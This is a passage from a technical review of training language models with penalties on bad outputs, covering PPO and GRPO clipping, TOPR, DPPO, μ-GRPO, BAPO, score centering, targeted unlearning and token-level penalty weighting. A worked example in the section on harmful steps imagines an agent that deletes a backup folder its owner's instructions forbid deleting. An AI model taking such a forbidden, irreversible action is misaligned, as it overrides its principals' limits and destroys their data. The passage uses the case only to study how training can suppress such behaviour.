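The second term pulls the model towards the good trajectories, and the third pushes it away from the bad ones without limit. If c is negative, the last term pulls the model back towards the whole record, including the bad trajectories. At c = −1, this pull exactly offsets the push away from the bad trajectories. The loss is certain to be bounded only once c reaches this value, where the bad trajectories have no influence.

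#### How far the baseline has to fall

A much smaller reduction may be enough in practice. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied REINFORCE on stored data with no ratio and only an adjustable baseline V. They prove what happens in an idealized model that has a separate logit for every possible response. If V is below the average reward of the record, training settles on

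π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − k)/(V_μ − V)

In this formula, r(y) is the reward of response y, not a ratio. V_μ is the average reward, and k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small example shows the effect of V. Suppose the record contains the correct answers A and B with frequencies of 40% and 20%, and the wrong answer C with a frequency of 40%. The average reward is 0.2. Training then ends with these probabilities:

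| Baseline V | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

C disappears in every case, but a higher baseline V also removes B, which is correct. When there are many possible answers, several can remain while V is below the average reward. When V equals the average, generally only one remains. Above the average, the answer that remains depends on where training starts, and it can be wrong.

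This theorem is compatible with the unbounded loss. Although the probabilities settle, Arnal and colleagues' proof shows that some logits grow in proportion to the number of steps whenever V is above the lowest reward. This growth is harmless in the idealized model, but a language model computes its logits from shared parameters, so the same growth could affect other responses.

#### Seven collapsed runs

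Arnal and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they set the baseline by shifting the average reward of eight sampled solutions up or down. They replaced the sampling model with the current model every 250 steps.

Accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as the baseline approached the average from below. When the baseline was at or above the average, both training and test accuracy collapsed, and they collapsed sooner with a higher baseline. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the baseline at the average collapsed. Setting the baseline 0.1 below the average made training more stable, and Arnal and colleagues suggest doing this as a small precaution, though they call for larger experiments.

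Results on other tests were mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares a lowered baseline with GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses the average reward as its baseline. With the lowered baseline, average accuracy over seven mathematics tests rose from 46.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 79.2% on MATH problems but fell from 63.3% to 58.8% on AMC competition problems.

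The average reward differs from problem to problem, which may help explain the earlier collapse of REINFORCE on GSM8K. About two thirds of the GSM8K solutions were correct, so a baseline of zero was below the overall average, but it was above the average for any problem that the model usually got wrong.

#### Two recommendations that seem to conflict

When half the solutions are correct, a shift of −0.1 gives each good trajectory a weight of 1.1 and each bad one 0.9, so the effective proportion of good trajectories is 55%. TOPR performed best at 10% to 20%, which requires a baseline well above the average. The ratio probably explains the difference. Without it, penalties keep their full weight, so the good trajectories have to outweigh them throughout training. TOPR can start with far more weight on the bad trajectories because that weight soon fades.

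Equal weights also don't keep the contributions of good and bad responses to the loss equal. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that subtracting the average reward makes the advantages sum to zero, but each advantage still multiplies a log-probability. If training has brought the average loss per token to 0.2 on good responses and 2 on bad ones, the bad responses contribute ten times as much. Dividing each response's probability by its probability under the model that produced it gives both sides a common reference, which a baseline alone can't do.

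Too much weight on failures can harm training even with fresh samples. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight of failed attempts. Extra weight on failures sped up learning at first, but later the reward declined and the answers became less varied. The output layer's weights changed mostly along a single direction, apparently because failures have little in common beyond being failures. Extra weight on successes made the model concentrate on a few similar solutions. The paper concludes that the best balance changes during training, so a fixed proportion of 10% to 20% may not suit every stage.

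### A lower baseline as imitation and as caution

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage. If δ is 0.1, advantages of 1 and −1 become 1.1 and −0.9. The extra 0.1 adds ordinary supervised training on every recorded trajectory, whatever its reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, therefore interpret the method as REINFORCE with an added term that keeps the model close to its data. Arnal and colleagues had instead justified it by arguing that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, since it might never make them itself.

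Cao and colleagues connect this imitation term to pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. A model trained on a fixed dataset may overestimate the reward of responses that rarely appear in it, because nothing in the data corrects the mistake. Pessimism means assuming that such responses are as bad as the data allow. They prove that, under certain conditions, training with the lowered baseline is equivalent to a game in which an opponent chooses the least favourable reward estimates that still fit the data.

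Without the shift, their guarantee requires the record to cover the responses of every model that training could reach. The shift removes this requirement, and the trained model is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as any model whose responses the record covers well. In the proof, the shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so with a hundred times as many prompts it is a tenth as large.

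The proof also requires a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Arnal and colleagues did not use. It therefore supports lowering the baseline in general but doesn't explain the seven collapsed runs. On a record of harmful behaviour, the imitation term trains the model slightly towards the harmful responses as well, but the net effect is still to train against them as long as the baseline stays above −1.

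According to Cao and colleagues, an off-policy update with no penalty for moving away from the reference model leaves the best possible model unchanged only if, at that model, it weights trajectories in proportion to their likelihood ratios, apart from those with an advantage of zero. TOPR can meet this condition when all rewards are 1 or −1, because a model that gives only good responses, in the same proportions as the record, has the same ratio for all of them and a ratio of zero for every bad one. With finer scores, TOPR would keep training at full weight towards any response with a positive reward, including a mediocre one. A developer who grades safety on a scale would therefore have to choose the zero point carefully.

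### Records from another model

Le Roux and colleagues always sampled from the model they were about to train, so every ratio started at 1. They note that samples from a different source would pose numerical difficulties, which a safety developer using old logs would face. Suppose the current model gives each token of a 300-token harmful response a probability 5% lower than the older model did. The ratio for the whole response is then about 2 × 10^(−7), so TOPR hardly penalizes it even on the first pass. This is reasonable if the model will never write anything similar, but the model could still produce the same instructions in other words.

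*Let It Flow* (2025) adapts the rule to train ROME, an agent model that acts over many steps. Like TOPR, the training applies truncated ratios only to negative samples, but it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, which makes the ratio less sensitive to unlikely tokens. For the same 300-token response, the weight is then 0.95 instead of almost zero, so the old log would still contribute to training. But the penalty would also fade far more slowly as the response became less likely. The weight would reach 0.1 only when token probabilities had fallen, by geometric mean, to a tenth of their recorded values, by which point the probability of the whole response would have fallen by a factor of 10^300.

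## Clipping and masking penalties in large-scale reinforcement learning

TOPR gradually reduces the penalty on a bad response. PPO and GRPO, the standard methods in large-scale reinforcement learning, cut it off abruptly, and they apply the cutoff to each token separately. Some limit is necessary because training at this scale is rarely fully on-policy. Developers reuse each batch of responses for several updates. They also tend to generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities, a problem called training–inference mismatch.

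### How PPO clips a penalty

Schulman and colleagues published proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017. For a token with likelihood ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function leaves r unchanged when it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With a typical ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a penalized token has an advantage of −1. If r has fallen to 0.7, the two candidates are −0.7 and −0.8. PPO keeps the smaller one, −0.8, which is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the penalty stops. If r has risen to 1.5, the candidates are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO keeps −1.5, which still depends on r, so the penalty continues.

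While the penalty is active, its weight is r × |A|, because the gradient of r is r times the gradient of the log-probability. As the token becomes less likely, the weight falls from |A| to 0.8|A| and then drops to zero, but clipping does not limit how far the weight rises if the token becomes more likely. If other updates, or a mismatch between the two programs, raise a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.005, the penalty becomes 50 times as strong.

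Dual clipping closes this gap with a second limit for penalized tokens. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes a common version that drops the penalty when the ratio exceeds 3. This prevents huge updates, but a bad token gets no penalty if it has become more than three times as likely. TOPR's cap would keep the penalty at a weight of 1.

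Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same clipping but computes the advantage from a group of responses to the same prompt:

A = (R − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If a fraction p of the group is good and the rest is bad, each bad response has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)), so a rare failure gets a strong penalty. With one failure among eight responses, the failure gets −2.6 and each success gets +0.4. If all eight responses are bad, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so GRPO could not use a file that contains only harmful responses to each request.

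### A hard stop or a taper

Clipping limits how far a token's probability can fall in each batch. When the current model generates the next batch, every ratio starts again near 1, so the probability can fall further. With a fixed dataset, the limit would never reset. If each token in a 100-token answer fell to 80% of its recorded probability, that exact answer would become about five billion times less likely. But a harmful decision that depends on a single token, such as an agent's choice to run a forbidden command, would still have 80% of its original probability.

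Clipping or masking a token's penalty removes only that token's own update. Updates for other tokens can still lower its probability through the shared parameters.

A hard stop has an advantage over a taper because it ends the penalty on an unlikely token entirely instead of leaving a small one, but it also discards information. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a trade-off between stable updates and efficient use of samples, and PPO's early stall in the GSM8K experiment fits this trade-off.

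*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the hard stop with a smooth gate. In place of r, the objective uses

f(r) = (4/τ) × σ(τ(r − 1))

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ sets how sharply the gate closes. The method uses a larger τ for penalized tokens than for rewarded ones, so their updates fade faster. The reason it gives is that a penalty spreads to many irrelevant tokens.

With an advantage of −1 and, for illustration, τ at 1, the penalty weights compare as follows:

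| Token's ratio r | PPO | PPO with dual clipping | Smooth gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Clipping hurts training more when the responses are old. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used each batch for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four or so. With the standard range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO clipped more and more tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.8% on five mathematics tests, against 47.3% with fresher responses. They then widened the range to 0 to 5, so that penalized tokens were no longer clipped. The model learned quickly at first and later collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained useful information, but some of the penalties that clipping had blocked were dangerous.

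### Masking half a percent of the updates

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated which updates are dangerous by starting with an unstable method and looking for the smallest change that would stabilize it. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them.

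The unstable method multiplied each token's update by its likelihood ratio and never stopped it. Training collapsed as the mismatch between the two programs grew. Qi and colleagues then added a mask that removed a token's update only if both of these conditions held:

- the token had a negative advantage;
- its probability under the training program was at least 0.5 lower than the probability recorded when the model wrote it.

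This mask kept training stable while removing at most about 0.5% of the updates. A looser mask, which required a fall of 0.8, did not prevent the collapse.

Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalizing a token the model considers probable can corrupt the model's knowledge. Every masked token was probable at first, because a probability can't fall by 0.5 unless it starts at 0.5 or higher.

But the mask did not generally protect probable tokens from penalties. A token recorded at a probability of 0.99 could be penalized until its probability dropped to 0.49, and the mask blocked further penalties only after that. Training remained stable despite those early penalties. This supports a different reading, that the damage comes from continuing to penalize a token after its probability has fallen.

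Neither explanation is complete. The mask also did not apply to tokens that were rare from the start. Such a token's probability could fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 without the token being masked, and training was still stable, although the token's small ratio had already reduced the penalty to almost nothing. The harmful cases seem to combine a high recorded probability with a large fall. Two experiments would better distinguish the explanations, one masking probable tokens from the first penalty onward and the other masking only tokens that are currently unlikely.

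A further test by Qi and colleagues complicates both readings. The 0.5 mask failed when they measured each token's fall in probability from a value that the training program had recomputed with the old weights, instead of the value recorded during generation. The recomputed values leave out the disagreement between the training and generation programs, so some of the dangerous updates probably involved tokens whose probability training had not lowered, but to which the two programs assigned very different probabilities.

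#### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's hard stop but changes what triggers it. In its simplest form, DPPO stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by more than a fixed amount. PPO instead uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It therefore continues to penalize a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, but stops penalizing one that falls from 0.010 to 0.007, a ratio of 0.7, even though the second token's probability has hardly changed.

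In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and stayed stable where the older methods often did not. It also raised the reward faster on two general preference datasets, where a reward model scored the responses.

However, removing the lower clipping limit for rare tokens is not always safe. In a separate GRPO experiment on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues removed it for tokens with a recorded probability below 0.1. Learning was much faster at first, but performance later dropped as the model's entropy collapsed. When they also removed the upper limit, so that rare tokens in good responses could gain more probability, learning was fast and stable. The squeezing effect would explain the loss of entropy, and rewarding unlikely tokens counteracts that loss.

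DPPO assumes that penalizing a token whose ratio is below 1 always moves the model further from the one that wrote the response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that this can be wrong, because a penalty also changes the probability of every other token. Its method masks an update only if it estimates that the update would move the whole distribution further away. The estimate is a local approximation and does not predict the exact result of a training step.

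### Penalties on text the model no longer reaches

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse in their own experiment to a different part of the response. The average ratio of penalized tokens dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed but stayed close to 1 in stable runs. They therefore marked a penalized token as a trigger when its ratio fell below 10^(−4), and tried masking different parts of the responses that contained a trigger.

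Masking only the triggers did not prevent the model from collapsing. Training stayed stable when the later tokens in the same response were masked but not the triggers, and also when the entire response was masked.

A trigger's ratio is tiny, so its penalty weight is almost zero. But suppose a wrong solution begins with a step that the model has since abandoned. If the model were forced to continue from that step, it might write the next 200 tokens much as before. Each of those tokens has a ratio near 1 and receives nearly the full penalty, although the current model would almost never reach them.

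The correct weight for a later token includes the ratio of everything before it:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₍ₜ₋₁₎

Token-level methods such as PPO and GRPO leave this factor out. Tian and colleagues prove that the resulting mismatch can be arbitrarily large even when every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. The unstable method in Qi and colleagues' experiment also omitted the factor, which may be part of why it failed even though its penalties faded with each token's own ratio.

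A taper therefore protects the model only if it depends on the right probability. TOPR uses the ratio of the whole response, so one token with a ratio of 10^(−4) reduces the penalty on all the others about ten thousandfold, if their own ratios are near 1. *Let It Flow* uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so one such token in a 300-token response with no other changes only lowers the weight to 0.97.

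#### Discarding the whole response

The method that Tian and colleagues built on this finding, μ-GRPO, uses the relaxed range and discards any penalized response that contains a trigger. They call this a veto. They trained five models for 4,096 updates each, with eight responses per problem, and report average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch |
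|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to old responses, and training took about a third less time than standard GRPO on average. The figures are somewhat flattering, because they come from whichever checkpoint scored best on the same tests. A run that collapsed late could still look good by this measure.

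The veto removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. The share was highest early in training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 15% in the first of four rounds and less than 0.4% in each later one. Raising the threshold from 10^(−4) to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%, so many penalties on tokens that had become ten times less likely were still useful.

In one variation, which resembles training on a fixed file, μ-GRPO used only responses written by the starting model for all 4,096 updates and still reached 45.7%. But the data contained correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and it included the probability of every token. A safety developer's old logs may lack these probabilities.

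### Stopping penalties earlier than rewards

Penalties can also do damage by outnumbering rewards. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how much tokens from good and bad responses contributed to the loss in a GRPO run. Penalized tokens were the majority and contributed most of the loss. The model failed often early in training, and it wrote longer responses to hard problems, so each failure supplied more tokens.

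Xi and colleagues then moved the two clipping limits separately. Raising the upper limit, which lets rewarded tokens gain more, improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets penalties continue longer, had the opposite effect on both. This agrees with the later drop that Qi and colleagues saw when they removed only the lower limit.

BAPO, short for balanced policy optimization with adaptive clipping, adjusts both clipping limits before each update. The lower limit starts at 0.6 and can rise to 0.9, where penalties stop once the probability has fallen by only 10%. The upper limit starts at 1.2 and can rise to 3. BAPO raises the limits in small steps until good responses contribute at least 40% of the loss or the limits reach their maximums.

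On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the gains were consistent but small:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 59.0% |
| With GRPO | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| With BAPO | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| With GRPO | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| With BAPO | 87.1% | 80.0% |

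Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain over GRPO is about one problem, though averaging over 16 attempts reduces the noise. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved more clearly, from 58.4% to 66.0% on the MATH problems.

The 40% target is well above the 10% to 20% of total weight at which TOPR worked best. However, the two figures measure different things, and TOPR's penalties fade sooner.

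#### DeepSeek's mask on old failures

Developers of large models have also adopted a one-sided mask. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports performance comparable to GPT-5, and credits this partly to a stable reinforcement learning method. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of technical notes on that report, DeepSeek excludes a response from training if it has a negative advantage and the divergence between the model that wrote it and the current model exceeds a threshold, so good responses stay in the training data however old they are.

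The rule addresses off-policy data from both repeated updates on one batch and disagreement between programs. Like the veto in μ-GRPO, it discards whole responses, but it does so based on how far the model has moved rather than on whether a single token has become very unlikely. DeepSeek's use of the mask is evidence that it is practical at a very large scale. We can't infer from the model's success how much the mask contributed, since many other parts of the training changed too.

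### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin argue that much of the instability comes from a bias that no clipping rule removes completely. If every response gets the same reward of +1, the model should learn nothing, and in on-policy training the updates do cancel on average. But if a slightly different model writes the responses, the updates no longer cancel, and training pulls the current model towards that other model.

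The average update at any point in a response therefore has two parts:

average update = average reward × drift direction + signal

The drift direction points towards the model that wrote the responses, and the signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. After a mistake, the average advantage is negative, so the drift pushes the current model away from whatever the other model tends to write next, including good text. This resembles the harmful penalties that Tian and colleagues found in the later parts of failed responses.

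Score centering subtracts the drift. In the four-token example, the logit changes were 1 − p(a) for the penalized token and p(v) for every other token, where p is the current model's distribution. Score centering replaces p with q, the distribution of the model that wrote the response. If all of that model's tokens receive the same penalty, the changes then cancel exactly on average. Storing the 128 most likely tokens at each position is enough to apply the correction, which added less than 1% to training time.

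Marek and Ryabinin tested this by rounding the numbers in the program that generates text, while the training program kept its usual precision. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With more severe rounding of the model's stored context, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With the most severe rounding, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and all the other methods ended below 5%. The comparison covered PPO, DPPO and TOPR, but most of the weaker methods were run only once.

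These tests show that a mask that works for a small mismatch can fail for a larger one. When Marek and Ryabinin added random noise to the weights of a small model, DPPO collapsed after about 160 steps at the lowest noise level and after 20 at the highest. The tests were deliberately extreme, so they don't show that DPPO or TOPR would fail under normal conditions.

The results also disagree with those of Qi and colleagues on truncated importance sampling. It was among the best methods here, but in their experiment it collapsed earlier than untruncated sampling. No single rule for large ratios has worked in every setup.

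Score centering is less suited to a fixed record of bad behaviour. It removes a bias, but the centred push on a penalized token is 1 − q(a), which does not shrink when the current model stops writing that token. Marek and Ryabinin recommend combining centering with importance sampling whenever the model can move far from the one that wrote the responses. That combination worked best in a test where they replaced the generating model only every 64 steps.

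They also ran a small experiment, which showed that whether penalties are dangerous depends heavily on where the responses come from. When a fixed model wrote all the responses, training was stable only without negative rewards. When the generating model was updated to follow the one in training, with a small mismatch between them, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable, and a mixture of positive and negative advantages was the most stable.

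### Why penalties alone can work on fresh samples

This distinction helps reconcile the collapses with the result of Zhu and colleagues, who improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B at mathematics by penalizing its wrong answers without rewarding correct ones. The gains extended beyond the MATH problems. Single-try accuracy rose from 41.0% to 60.9% on AMC competition problems and from 6.1% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. The share of AIME 2025 problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 46.7% to 53.3%.

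Their training was close to on-policy. The model answered 1,024 problems at a time, and each update apparently used 256 of them, so the model wrote new answers after about four updates. Few tokens' probabilities can fall far in four updates, and on-policy penalties fade on their own as the model makes the penalized mistake less often.

Tian and colleagues checked this directly on the same model. When they ran μ-GRPO with four updates per batch, the veto never removed a token, which means that no penalized token fell to a ten-thousandth of its recorded probability. With 1,024 updates per batch, penalized tokens fell that far often enough to destroy the model.

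Generating fresh responses does not fully prevent collapse, because the mismatch between programs remains. Qi and colleagues saw collapses even in training that regularly generated new responses. Marek and Ryabinin find that a milder mismatch takes longer to cause visible damage, so a short run can look stable when a longer one would not.

The effect of penalties alone also depends on what the model can already do. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, penalties raised its single-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with reasoning on. Training only on correct answers brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have uncovered an ability the model already had.

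When Zhu and colleagues also rewarded correct answers, at a tenth of the weight given to wrong ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 76.6% of MATH problems on a single try, about one percentage point more than with penalties alone. It kept nearly all its variety over 256 tries. This fits the TOPR paper, which favours weighting training mostly towards failures.

The main difficulty with on-policy penalties for rare harmful behaviour is finding examples to penalize. If a model gives a harmful response to 0.1% of requests, a group of eight samples will include a harmful response less than 1% of the time. A developer can search for requests that provoke the behaviour more often, or use stored records, but a penalty on stored records needs a limit that accounts for how much the model has changed since they were made.

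## Penalizing only the harmful steps of a trajectory

With clipping, masks and tapers, probabilities determine when a penalty stops, regardless of which part of the response was harmful. This matters little for a short answer that is harmful throughout, but an agent's trajectory can contain hundreds of tokens of competent work and one bad decision.

### Ten steps, one of them harmful

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. It reads the owner's instructions, which forbid deleting backups, but later deletes a backup folder. The table counts only the tokens the agent wrote, and assumes the model gave each one a probability of 0.9, except the one that names the backup folder, which got 0.2. Gradient ascent pushes a token's own logit down by 1 minus its probability, and the last column adds up these pushes.

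| Step | Action | Tokens | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folders | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Check how full the disk is | 20 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Read the owner's instructions | 30 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Find the largest log files | 40 | 4.0 |
| 5 | Compress the old logs | 60 | 6.0 |
| 6 | Check that the compressed files open | 50 | 5.0 |
| 7 | Check the free space, which is still too low | 40 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Delete the backup folder | 20 | 2.7 |
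| 9 | Check the free space again | 30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | Tell the owner what changed, including the deletion | 90 | 9.0 |

The deletion accounts for 5% of the tokens and 7% of the push. The rest of the penalty trains the model against listing folders, reading instructions and checking its work. Step 10, the honest report, receives the largest share of the push, so training makes it less likely along with the deletion. With a fixed file, the pushes on harmless tokens also grow as training continues.

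Good responses can offset this. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts and only one deletes the backups. If all eight begin with the same seven steps and every token counts equally, the rewards for the other attempts cancel the penalty on those steps, because the eight advantages add up to zero. A file that contains only harmful trajectories has no good responses to cancel the penalty.

A penalty that fades as the whole trajectory becomes less likely can also fade because the harmless steps became less likely. If each of the 380 harmless tokens becomes 1% less likely, the trajectory's likelihood ratio falls to about 0.02. TOPR would then almost stop penalizing the trajectory, even if the agent is still as likely as before to delete the backups once it reaches step 8.

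### Separating unwanted words from common ones

Unlearning has a similar problem, because most words in an answer to be forgotten are ordinary. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) therefore separated the ordinary words from the rest before training. On TOFU, they asked ChatGPT to pick out the words that directly answer the question, such as a place of birth. For longer texts, they used DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. They hid one word at a time and treated it as ordinary if DistilBERT guessed it correctly.

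Restricting the penalty to the unwanted words was not enough. When they did this with NPO, the loss on the general words still rose, although nothing penalized them directly. Their method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), makes two further changes. It trains the model normally on the general words of the forgotten answers, and it replaces NPO's likelihood ratio with a difference in logits:

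L = −(2/β) log σ(β(z_ref − z))

Here z is the average logit of the unwanted tokens, and z_ref is its value under the reference model. Raising the logits of other tokens lowers an unwanted token's probability but doesn't reduce this loss. In the four-token example, a step of size 1 with this loss lowers D's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.604, 0.302, 0.091 and 0.004. Gradient ascent moved A to 0.68 and B to 0.25. In a real model, the shared parameters would still cause some spillover.

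On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent on unwanted words | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| NPO on unwanted words | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NPO on unwanted words, with a retain loss | 0.79 | 0.56 |
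| TPO with a retain loss | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Penalizing only selected words preserved most of the model's utility under gradient ascent, but the model still failed the forgetting test. With NPO, selection alone recovered little, and most of TPO's gain came from its other two changes.

TPO still needed a retain loss on longer texts. Without one, TPO reduced the score on retained text to 0.0 on both parts of MUSE, as NPO did. With a retain loss, TPO scored 40.2 on the Harry Potter books and NPO scored 10.6, but their scores on the news articles were close, at 43.7 and 42.4.

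Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits facts expressed in particular words. Hazardous knowledge is often spread over many ordinary words. A recipe for a poison, for example, may contain no single word that a model should forget.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, correct responses to the same prompt can help identify which tokens a penalty should spare. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, first measured how much GRPO's penalties suppress the likelihood of correct responses. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses, made one GRPO update and recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the correct ones. They then reset the model and repeated the update without penalties.

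For two of the three models, the likelihood of correct responses rose substantially more without the penalties. For the third, the effect varied by question. With the penalties, some correct responses gained very little likelihood or became less likely. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly and used the right method, but dropped 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token of that response equally.

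Their remedy gives each token in a wrong response a score:

score = Σ α × ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩

The sum runs over all tokens of the correct responses. The vectors h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the two tokens, and α measures how similar the two tokens' effects on the logits are. The score is close to the CHES score for preference pairs, but it ranks tokens instead of whole pairs. A high score means penalizing the token would also lower the probability of correct responses. In the example about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. The method reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, and it needs no judge beyond the check of the final answer.

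In the single-update test, sparing these tokens helped the correct responses much more than sparing the same number of random ones. Full training runs improved less. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger gain is fragile because it comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-problem test. Removing all penalties lowered another model's average from 41.1% to 39.8%, so the penalties were useful overall.

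#### Good searches before wrong answers

The problem is more severe for agents, whose early steps are often right even when the final answer is wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of the wrong trajectories began with a search that found the same documents as a correct trajectory. In one pair, both attempts searched for the winner of a rugby league final and received nearly identical results. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other only "North Queensland", so GRPO penalized a good search.

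The probability of the first search fell faster than the probability of the next action, and it dropped sharply after about 120 steps. The model then began to write nonsense before searching. All four models collapsed within 300 steps under plain GRPO. The reward kept rising for dozens of steps after correct responses had started to lose probability, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed this warning sign.

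Deng, Li and colleagues kept the penalties but protected the good trajectories. They added a loss that applies when an update lowers the total log-likelihood of an action in a trajectory with a non-negative advantage, and only to the tokens whose likelihood fell. None of the four models collapsed with this loss. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven question-answering tests, compared with 35.0% for GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse. PPO reached 43.1% without this protection, so part of the gain only makes up for GRPO's instability.

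### Penalties that avoid what good responses share

ResRL compares each penalized token with good responses in a different way. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, collect the model's internal vectors for tokens in the good responses to a prompt and find the 64 directions in which these vectors vary most. For each token in a bad response, they then measure how much of its vector x lies outside those directions:

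residual = ‖x − Px‖²/d

Px is the part of x that the 64 directions can reproduce, and d is the number of dimensions. After rescaling the residuals to values z between 0 and 1, they set the penalty weight to

w = ξ + (1 − ξ)z

where ξ is a small minimum weight. A token that looks like part of a good response gets a weight near ξ, and one that looks unlike any good response gets the full penalty.

Lin and colleagues compared ResRL with the method of Zhu and colleagues that weights rewards at a tenth of penalties. ResRL uses the same weighting, so the comparison mainly tests the token weights. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was:

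| Model | GRPO | Rewards at a tenth of penalties | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

ResRL also worked for agents. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it succeeded in 86.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. The two methods differ in both their token weights and their balance of rewards and penalties, so the gap can't be attributed to the token weights alone. A test on function calls over several turns better isolates their effect, with ResRL scoring 41.3% and the method without token weights scoring 36.4%.

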